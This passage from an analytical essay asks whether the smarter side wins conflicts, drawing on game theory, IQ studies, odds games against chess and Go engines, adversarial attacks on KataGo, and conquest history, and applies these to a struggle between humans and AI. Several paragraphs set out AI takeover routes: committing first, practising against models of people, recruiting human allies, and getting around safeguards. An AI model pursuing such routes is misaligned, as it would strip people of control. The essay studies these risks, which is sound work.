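Suppose that if the first player goes left, the second player chooses between the first player's best and worst outcomes, and if she goes right, the second player chooses between two middling ones. Whether she should go left depends on what the second player wants. A naive player considers only her own payoffs when a game is new, so she will often be wrong. A sophisticated player may have seen second players choose between the same two outcomes in a different game, and can use what she learned about their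 preferences.

The sophisticated player has much less to learn. With 100 possible outcomes, a second player might have to choose between any of 4,950 pairs, but there are 100 million ways to assign the outcomes to the game's four end points. Someone who learns preferences can therefore keep up with a rate of change that is too fast for someone who has to learn every game separately.

Robalino and Robson make this precise by letting the number of games played between one new outcome and the next grow roughly as $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of new outcomes so far. If each player has two actions and $\alpha$ is between 1 and 3, players who learn others' preferences and respond optimally take over the whole population, even if sophistication carries a small penalty. If $\alpha$ is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast even for the sophisticated players. If $\alpha$ is above 3, the naive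 players have already seen most of the games they face, so even a small penalty for sophistication might give the naive players an advantage.

I think Stahl and Robalino and Robson disagree less than it first appears.

A good habit is enough in the familiar situation Stahl models, but no fixed habit is good enough when situations keep changing, as in Robalino and Robson's model. But they compare players who reason about others' preferences with players who don't, so their result doesn't show whether ever more sophisticated reasoning keeps helping. Stahl doubted that it would. Mohlin (2009) also studied players who differ in how many steps they think ahead, and found that under plausible assumptions evolution leaves several fairly unsophisticated types coexisting.

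Robalino and Robson's result also depends on large populations and random matching. Under these conditions, no single player can change what others believe about players in her position, so she gains nothing by bluffing about her preferences. If there were only one player in each position, a player might act against her immediate interests to mislead the other. The model therefore leaves out the tactics that help Ruth in Chicken.

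### Students playing for money

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested how much intelligence helps people in a competitive game. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 60-question test of abstract reasoning and split the students in each session into a top half and a bottom half by score. The students then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, everyone chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 percent of the group's average won $6.

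If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose 0. But choosing 0 can lose against ordinary people. If the other two choose 40 and 50, the average of all three numbers is 30 and the target is 21, so the player who chose 40 wins. Choosing 25 would have beaten them both. To do well, a player has to predict how far the others will reason, not just work out the equilibrium.

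In the first round, intelligence made almost no difference. The half with higher intelligence scores chose 42.9 on average and the lower-scoring half chose 43.6, and in groups that mixed the two, earnings did not differ significantly. The earnings gap grew as the game went on. In the last five rounds, the high scorers in mixed groups earned $0.44 more per round than the low scorers, and in the final round they earned $0.79 more. Over all ten rounds they earned $3.56 more, about $21.80 compared with $18.20.

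This supports the presumption, since the players' interests were opposed and the smarter ones earned more. But the advantage was modest and took several rounds to appear. The two halves' average test scores also differed by only 7 points, so we can't tell from this experiment what a much larger gap would do. Gill and Prowse estimate that even the high scorers in mixed groups earned $4.61 less than they could have with the best level of reasoning. They also measured the personalities of 270 students and found that the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones earned more, although cognitive ability had a larger effect on how people played.

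When players can gain by cooperating, intelligence can help in a different way. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups of higher and lower intelligence and had them play repeated games within their own group. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12.

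After each round, the game continues with a certain probability $\delta$. Defecting gains a player 2 points now but may cost 23 points in every later round. Against a partner who responds to one defection by defecting forever, cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{48}{1-\delta} \ge 50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.08. People still have to notice this and resist the temptation each time.

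In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), an earlier version of the study, both kinds of group started with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 percent in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. Proto and colleagues found no difference between the groups when the game was less likely to continue, which suggests that the more intelligent players weren't simply nicer.

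The more intelligent players did better here by working together, and nobody had to lose for them to gain. The experiment kept the groups apart, so it doesn't show what happens when a smart player meets a less smart one. Proto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Burks and others in which people with higher IQ scores sent more money to a stranger who could keep it all. A perfectly selfish reasoner who expected the stranger to be selfish too would have sent nothing.

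Even expert reasoners don't behave consistently. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Reasoning backwards from the last turn shows that a selfish player should stop immediately, although both players would earn more if they carried on for a while. Gill and Prowse report that every chess grandmaster who moved first in one field experiment stopped immediately, but none did in a close replication.

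### When theory favours the smarter player

The case for the smarter player is strongest when interests are opposed, when new situations keep arising but past experience still helps, when there are many rounds, and when the other side can't commit first. A struggle for control between people and a superintelligent agent might not meet all these conditions. A war that destroyed power stations and data centres could be terrible for both sides, which would make the struggle more like Chicken than matching pennies. People might then gain by committing in advance to a response that no official could call off, such as an automatic shutdown. But the agent might commit first, leaving people to decide whether to back down.

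## How large a disadvantage can better play overcome?

In a struggle with a newly built AI system, people would start with far more resources, so it matters how large a disadvantage greater skill can overcome. We can measure this in chess, because strong players often give weaker ones "odds" by starting the game without one or more of their own pieces. We know both players' ratings before the game and roughly what the missing pieces are worth. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set is worth 39 points, not counting the king. We can remove more of the stronger player's pieces until that player stops winning.

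### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with the engine at a disadvantage. titotal was rated about 1100 and the engine about 3549, so on equal terms the Elo formula gives titotal a one in 1.3 million chance of winning.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it played without its two bishops, titotal won about half, though this figure is rough because it seems to come from only four games. When Stockfish was missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one, a win rate of about 2 percent. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every time.

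titotal's strategy was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. At the start of a game without Stockfish's queen, titotal had 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the score is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50 percent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook is less useful because it starts in the corner and takes a long time to join the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

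titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, since you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that an amateur can beat even Stockfish: "All I need is an extra queen." At some level of disadvantage, a task becomes too hard for any amount of intelligence. titotal admitted that the experiment tells us very little about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with an AI system.

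Extra resources also help people more when they know how to use them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level, but perhaps 50 to an eight-year-old, because children often lose pieces by accident.

### Engines that practise playing from behind

The results changed when people began to train engines specifically for odds games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built around a neural network. According to *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024), its regular networks played much worse as more pieces went missing, and they sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as if a missing bishop were still on the board. To improve on this, the developers had an earlier version play without a knight against an engine that imitates strong human players, and trained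 a new network on these games (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024).

Playing without a knight, the new network beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. According to Marcogio9, the best earlier result by an engine at this handicap and speed was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches against grandmasters.

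Leela's bots have since played many strong opponents. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that a player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move.

| Human side | Missing from the bot's side | Time limit | Bot's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 83% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 88% |
| Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 68% |
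| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 71% |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen (Xiong had no queenside knight) | 3 min + 1 s | 41% |

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, played 16 games against the chess bot Leela, which started each game without a knight. He won the first game, drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). His score of 12.5 percent was much better than the 4 percent that other players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games. Nakamura expected an extra rook to make more of a difference, but he lost the match in which Leela started without a rook by 9.5 points to 4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He also drew a very fast match in which Leela had no queen.

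The Jerusalem event is a stricter test because it had prize money, safeguards against cheating and enough time for people to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot, playing without one of its rooks, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Its opponents' average rating was 2166. Under the Elo formula, the bot's 71 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over them, or a performance rating of 2321. This may be too low, since most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably better than their ratings suggested.

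Players with an extra rook needed near-perfect play to beat the bot. The website that hosted the games measures accuracy by checking a player's moves with Stockfish. Everyone who beat the bot had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

In 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games in which the bot started without its queen and the player started without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that several grandmasters and many International Masters tried. Only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, with 20 points to the bot's 14. A second challenge, in which the bot plays without its two knights, began in March 2026.

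titotal had won 90 percent of games with an extra queen in 2023. By December 2025, a person needed nearly the strength of an International Master just to break even with the Leela bot that plays without a queen, at least in blitz. Time pressure may explain some of this difference, but most of those masters are well over a thousand points stronger than titotal. So anyone who took titotal's numbers as a general estimate of what superhuman chess skill can overcome would have been far too optimistic about the human side.

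titotal's main conclusion is still correct. A bare king can't checkmate anyone, however well it moves, and the limit shows up long before that. A commenter on LessWrong who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess beat a Leela bot that was missing both bishops and both knights, after about nine attempts.

### Why the stronger engine does worse

An ordinary chess engine chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. This is sensible from an equal position, because a move that is good against the best reply is good against any other. But an engine playing without its queen loses to perfect play whatever it does, so it has little basis for choosing between its moves.

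Suppose an engine in a losing position can either play a solid move or set a trap. The solid move leads to a long endgame that a human opponent would win 95 percent of the time. The trap fails immediately if the opponent sees it, but 30 percent of players at the opponent's level don't. The trap loses faster than the solid move against a perfect opponent, but wins six times as often against a person. To calculate this, the engine needs some model of which mistakes people make.

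Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much this matters. Leela looks ahead by examining possible continuations one position at a time. As it examines more of them, its ordinary search pays more and more attention to the opponent's best replies. Joshi's version stops updating its forecast of each reply after a set number of looks. It then keeps considering replies in the same proportions, including the bad ones, while continuing to search for its own best moves. Joshi tested both versions without a queen against a fixed opponent:

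| Positions examined per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, giving the engine more time improved its results at first and then worsened them. The engine played better chess in general, but it also expected replies that its opponent wouldn't find. With Joshi's search, more time kept improving the results.

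The bots' success doesn't depend only on a good model of the opponent. One forum user suggested that Leela's tricks would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed. He argued that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent, so a player with fewer pieces should always avoid even exchanges. titotal's strategy applies the same reasoning to the player with more pieces. But Kaufman's strongest evidence comes from tests against bots trained on human games, and he thinks the advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines.

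### Time limits and online games

More thinking time helps people a great deal. In blitz games against players in the world's top 50, the Leela bot without a rook had a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in the slower games in Jerusalem. The bot played quickly in both cases, so nearly all the extra time went to its opponents. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at classical time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Kaufman thinks Nakamura's knight-odds match would be about even with just ten minutes each plus five seconds a move.

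How many pieces superhuman skill is worth depends on the human opponent and how long they have to think. If the engine starts without a knight, the human still has no real chance in a three-minute game, but the game is roughly even for a strong grandmaster with an afternoon to think.

Most of the games against Leela come from casual online play, which probably makes the bots look better than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, sorts these games by handicap, rating and time limit, and reports human win rates a little lower than its author expected from experience. People who keep winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing may stay because they find it interesting. Many also try to play as fast as the bot, and play worse than they would against a person. A reader added that players may resign early because the games don't affect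 their rating and the bot always accepts a rematch. Some of the groups are also small or unusual, and one user who played more than a thousand games distorts the results for a whole rating band.

These problems affect the Jerusalem result much less, because the players played a fixed number of games with money at stake. But the result comes from only 31 games, so we shouldn't read much into a difference of 50 or 100 rating points.

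### Two stones in Go

The weaker side can also train. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games out of three against KataGo, the strongest Go program, with a two-stone handicap. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that he had put his chances at about 10 percent. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had suggested before the match that he might need as many as six stones.

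Two stones are worth about 18 points of territory. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that in the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning rose above 99 percent before a mistake in one corner let KataGo take over. In the second, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. This left less room for complications and so helped protect his lead, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. titotal exchanged pieces for the same reason, since a simple position favors a player who is ahead in resources but behind in skill.

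Shin said KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks when behind. If he is right, KataGo had the problem Joshi found in ordinary chess search, and a version trained to set traps for people might have beaten him. Shin had also spent months studying KataGo, and the commentator Park Jung-sang thought winning even with three stones would have been difficult if people hadn't spent the past ten years learning from AI programs. But three games is a small sample, and Shin wasn't confident he could keep winning with two stones.

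### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Shin is at least an excellent Go player, but the programs trained for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lose to amateurs and still beat KataGo without a handicap.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead had their program play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and trained it only on its own moves in those games. It could also run KataGo's neural network on any position to see how the network would respond. In the games themselves, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

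The first program Wang and colleagues trained beat a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the program took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick, they trained a second program, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14 percent of KataGo's computing power. It still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned this second trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

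KataGo beats professionals but loses to a program that amateurs can beat. Czarnecki and colleagues found that circular results like this are rare among very strong strategies. A perfect player couldn't lose this way, so KataGo must be further from perfect than its results against people suggest.

A rating can't reveal such a weakness, because it measures average strength. Let $u(\sigma, \tau)$ be the probability that strategy $\sigma$ beats strategy $\tau$, and let $q(\tau)$ be the share of opponents who use $\tau$. Then

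$$\text{average strength} = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\, u(\sigma,\tau), \qquad \text{worst-case strength} = \min_\tau u(\sigma,\tau)$$

If one opponent in a million uses the ring trick, KataGo's average win rate falls by about a millionth, but its worst-case chance of winning is below 3 percent. The average is the right number for predicting a game against an ordinary opponent, but the worst case matters more against someone who has studied KataGo and can choose any strategy.

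A mistake that people find easy to understand can be hard to fix in a superhuman program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trick. The repaired program defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers beat it. One of them used an entirely different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

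For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds, with 18 percent of the defender's games against the latest attacker. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but new ones still won many of their games against it:

| Defender | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
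| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27 percent figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games needed less than 5 percent as much training computation as the defender.

The third repair, a Go program built with a different type of neural network, had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat, especially when it had time to search. But the programs had learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring that differ only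 slightly to a human player.

A weaker player may not always be able to find a trick like this. Wang and colleagues could test their program against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it lost nothing by failing. People could look for an AI system's weaknesses in the same way, by testing copies of it before release. An AI system planning to take control would probably have few chances to practise against real governments, but it might practise against models of people, as Leela did.

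## Has intelligence given humans power over animals and over each other?

Humans have competed with other animals for land and food without the agreed rules of chess or Go, and have won almost everywhere. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide about forests and hunting. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Stuart Russell's warning about "the gorilla problem", which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

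Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we will have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than we are. He gives no separate argument that more intelligent systems will be more powerful. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do, and he calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. These definitions make intelligence and power nearly the same thing, but they also mean that a machine isn't more intelligent than people just because it is better at mathematics.

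Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, makes the point more carefully in what he calls the second species argument. He argues that humans control the world because our intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems will eventually be better than us at the tasks by which we keep that control, and if they don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo's version is about particular tasks, so it avoids the problem with Russell's definitions, but it still requires showing that AI systems will be better at those tasks. Ngo also thinks intelligence was only part of the reason for human success, and writes in his conclusion that we wouldn't have got anywhere without a relentless drive to survive and thrive.

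Joe Carlsmith likes the argument and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI, but he also calls it "very far from airtight logic". It generalises from one species, and other animals don't show the same pattern. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense. A defender can answer that elephants and moths hardly compete for anything. Leopards and chimpanzees are a better test, since leopards sometimes kill and eat chimpanzees, which are presumably smarter.

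### Big brains, and then a long wait

People with brains much like ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years but have farmed for only about the last 12,000. If a large brain were enough to control the world, we would expect people to have controlled it from the start. A modern physicist alone in a forest without tools could not decide what happens to the gorillas there.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that human power came from language and from technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees use sticks and stones, but only humans systematically build on their ancestors' inventions. According to Vinding, this leap came after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. It happened between early and modern humans, over thousands of years, as people exchanged knowledge and stored it outside their heads.

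The last two centuries fit this account well. Russell notes that world output per person grew tenfold between 1820 and 2010. That is about seven generations, far too few for evolution to have made people much smarter. Instead, the stock of machines and knowledge grew, and so did the number of people who worked together to use them.

Humans had some power even before they had farms and factories. Foragers with stone tools settled every continent except Antarctica, and they probably helped to wipe out many large animals on the way. But they also had language and hunting techniques learned from their elders, so their success doesn't show what human intelligence can achieve without culture.

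### Toddlers against chimpanzees

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, even young children should do better on every kind of mental task. If humans are instead specialised for learning from each other, young children should be ahead mainly on social tasks and get ahead on the rest later by learning from adults. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

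Each child or ape did the same 16 kinds of task, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward when its location changed, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, the children and apes had to copy a solution they had just watched, use a person's gestures to find a reward, or work out what somebody was trying and failing to do.

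| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were better at using the stick. On the social tasks, the children got about twice as many right as either kind of ape. This is good evidence against the idea that humans are born with more of one general ability from which everything else follows.

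The experiment has some limits. Herrmann and colleagues compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average and much further along in their development. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees on physical problems, and some of that lead may come from the brain maturing after toddlerhood rather than from teaching. The experimenters were also human, so the apes had to read the gestures and intentions of another species, which may have lowered their social scores.

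### Culture needs a certain kind of mind

Someone who defends the second species argument can accept all of this, because learning from others is a mental ability too. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home doesn't learn to read, even if people try to teach it. Print and language spread ideas, but, as *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* notes, imitation would be pointless if no individual could come up with anything new. So culture may be how a difference in intelligence turned into a difference in power, rather than a rival explanation of human power.

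That difference may have been fairly small. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo doubts that the basic way our brains work has changed much since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, because the two brains are so similar and evolution had little time. If he is right, a modest mental advantage was enough to start a process that eventually gave humans control over the gorillas' future, so a gap in intelligence doesn't have to be enormous to matter. It would also mean that nobody could have predicted from the size of the gap how much power humans would have, or when they would get it.

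AI systems may also be better than people at sharing what they learn, as one of Patel's readers argued. One contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* accepts that AI systems could pass on knowledge much better than we do, but isn't sure that this would matter as much as the difference between passing on knowledge and hardly passing it on at all.

Vinding makes the same objection at length. He calls the human leap a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. Humanity went from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets very accurately, and from harvesting no energy except food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A smarter mind can only improve those predictions slightly and harvest more energy. He also thinks that, while chimpanzees have no theories that apply to us, we can understand a good deal about minds more capable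 than our own, because physics, economics and game theory would apply to them too.

This is a strong reply to people who say that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, but a weaker reply to the worry that it would have power over us. The growth since 1820 was also an increase in things people already had, yet an army from 2010 would quickly destroy one from 1820. Both armies would be on the same side of Vinding's leap, and the officers of 1820 could understand why they were losing.

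Unlike us, gorillas also had no institutions to protect them. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on LessWrong, describes much of human power as "keyholder" power. A rich woman is powerful because banks and companies respond to her signature and passwords. A clever stranger can't use her money unless he finds a way around these safeguards. Humans faced no such safeguards when they gained power over animals, so their rise is little evidence of how well the safeguards would hold. The essay still suggests that a mind far smarter than everyone around it could get around them, perhaps by inventing new technology.

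### Do smarter people get more?

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that measured people's intelligence and tracked how they did in education, work and income. It found that intelligence predicts success well, but on the whole not overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' social position. RIOT IQ (2026), which sells intelligence tests, reports that the paper's correlation between intelligence and income was 0.23. A correlation of 0 means that test scores don't help to predict income, and 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Jay Zagorsky found a slightly higher correlation of 0.30 when he followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook.

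A correlation of 0.23 explains only about 5 percent of the variation in income, since 0.23² is about 0.05. To see what it means for the smarter-wins presumption, suppose we pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher test score earns more. If scores and incomes both follow bell curves after suitable rescaling, and $r$ is the correlation between them, we win the bet with probability

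$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 57 percent for a correlation of 0.23 and 60 percent for 0.30. So someone who relied on the presumption would be right more often than not, but still wrong about two times in five.

The same assumptions help to explain why the richest people aren't the smartest. With a correlation of 0.23, people in the top 1 percent of incomes would score about 9 IQ points above average. More than a quarter of the population scores higher than that. The difference isn't trivial, but other factors clearly have more influence on who gets to the top, as Patel also says about politicians.

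Income is also a poor measure of who wins a conflict. A good dentist may earn a lot without making anyone poorer or giving anyone orders. Some of the correlation between intelligence and income might also exist because well-off parents give their children both better schools and better contacts, in which case intelligence would affect income less than the correlation suggests.

But the figure could also understate what intelligence does for a group. Most of the value of an invention can go to people other than the inventor, as with Trevithick's steam engine, and a comparison of individual incomes misses this benefit. Comparing whole countries could capture it, but we couldn't tell whether higher test scores led to wealth or the reverse, because wealth pays for schools and health care, which raise scores. Many countries also lack tests of a representative sample.

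### How much do small differences tell us about large ones?

Age predicts how many words a child knows very well among children aged two to twelve, but hardly at all among children aged seven to seven and a half. A year's growth may have the same effect in both groups, but the children in the second group are too close in age for the effect to stand out, which statisticians call range restriction.

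The second species argument is about gaps in intelligence much larger than those between people, so the weak correlation with income may be misleading in the same way. If an extra IQ point kept the same average effect on income, and luck and other factors mattered no more than they do now, a spread of intelligence ten times as wide would raise the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.92. We can also work out how often the smarter of two people would earn more for a given gap:

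| Gap in IQ points | Chance that the smarter person earns more |
|---|---|
| 15 | 57% |
| 30 | 63% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 150 | 95% |

As with the link between mathematical and political ability, a weak effect can add up over a large gap, but only if it stays linear far beyond the observed range. IQ scores also rank people against other people, so a gap of 150 points between a person and an AI system has no clear meaning. Income could also depend on things that more intelligence can't replace, such as owning land.

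Vinding doubts that the range of human ability is narrow. In chess, a beginner has a rating of around 300 and Carlsen has reached 2882, while Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible player. On these figures, the gap between a beginner and the best human would be more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

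The estimate of perfect play may be too low, since nem's rating of 3640 for Stockfish 17 is already above it. A more serious problem is that beginners differ from Carlsen largely because he has studied and practised chess for most of his life. The wide human range in chess therefore reflects how much people can learn more than how much their brains differ. Still, that range counts against the popular picture in which a village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side, with a superintelligence far from both, at least if we rank minds by what they can do.

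### Three conquests

In a post for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo compares three conquests from the early sixteenth century to explore whether a small group can take over a large part of the world without first having most of its resources. He warns that he is not a historian, and he calls the conquerors successful only in the sense that they got what they wanted.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
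|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 on landing | 168 on arrival | Usually about 1,000 |
| Technology | Steel, horses, cannons | Steel, horses, guns | Better ships and armour, but sometimes fewer cannons than the enemy |
| Disease | Smallpox, partway through | Plague, already under way | No role |
| Local help | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the end | Some Inca generals, a puppet emperor | Allies from local conflicts |

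When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztec Empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace, but lost control of the capital in 1520 and had to fight his way out. He took the city in 1521 with the help of the Tlaxcalans, who had already been thinking of rebelling. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru during a civil war, ambushed the Inca emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade by capturing strategic ports, and had largely succeeded by 1513.

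Readers of the post suggested that disease explains the victories in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled the city, that it killed his allies too, and that he still had to defeat a huge army. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Kokotajlo thinks that epidemics created chaos the Spaniards could exploit, and that later ones made it much easier for settlers to take over the Americas.

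Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons are the whole explanation either. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better. He guesses that the difference was cunning. The conquerors knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise, while their opponents often misjudged them.

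This thought experiment changes more than the cunning of the people with the guns. Local warriors wouldn't have had the Spaniards' resistance to smallpox. They also couldn't have claimed to represent a powerful foreign king, which Kokotajlo thinks may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get audiences with the emperors. Much of what we know about the Spaniards' cleverness also comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that their letters and memoirs infantilised the local people to justify the conquest.

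We should also be careful in estimating how often such conquests succeed. Kokotajlo argues that three conquests by men from one small region can't be luck, and that there weren't many failed attempts. But he found Afonso by looking for another success, and estimating the odds requires looking just as hard for expeditions that were forgotten because they failed. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

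These doubts don't overturn his main conclusion that a small group can sometimes take over an empire without starting with more resources than the empire has. But Cortés used his very few initial resources to get many more before the final battle. By then he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, so roughly 99 percent of his army was local, and it may have been as large as the Aztec army.

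### Was it intelligence?

Smallpox was not a form of intelligence. Generations of smiths and engineers used their intelligence to develop steel and cannons, but Cortés would have had the same cannons even if he had been unintelligent. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the cannons are part of his environment, as is the Aztecs' unpopularity among their neighbours.

Choosing allies well and planning several moves ahead count as intelligence on almost any definition, but Kokotajlo attributes even this European advantage mostly to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a hundred years capturing ports and building forts around Africa. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them. If the two sides had traded histories, the Aztecs might have been the more cunning side. We have no reason to think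 that either side had better minds, so these cases aren't evidence about whether the side with better minds wins.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system's intelligence might give it the same benefits that experience gave the conquerors. This is possible because a system that learns fast enough may not need a century of practice. It would also start with much of humanity's recorded knowledge, whereas the Aztecs had no Spanish books to read before Cortés landed. But the conquests are not evidence that intelligence can replace experience, because the conquerors had the experience.

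We could instead define intelligence broadly enough to include weapons, knowledge and skill at making alliances. The smarter side then did win in Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean. But this definition again makes the presumption that the smarter side will win close to trivial, and the presumption doesn't help us predict what happens when one side has the better mind and the other has the weapons.

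Kokotajlo draws a lesson about alliances. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots, after which the advisers somehow end up in charge. An AI system that took this route would need people with their own reasons for siding with it, as the Tlaxcalans had for siding with Cortés.

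## What happens when stronger AI systems deal with weaker ones and with people?

Companies already let AI systems bargain for them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses AI agents to agree on minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Researchers can therefore test the presumption that the smarter agent wins fairly directly, by giving the two sides models of different strength and comparing the deals.

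### A week of trading in an office

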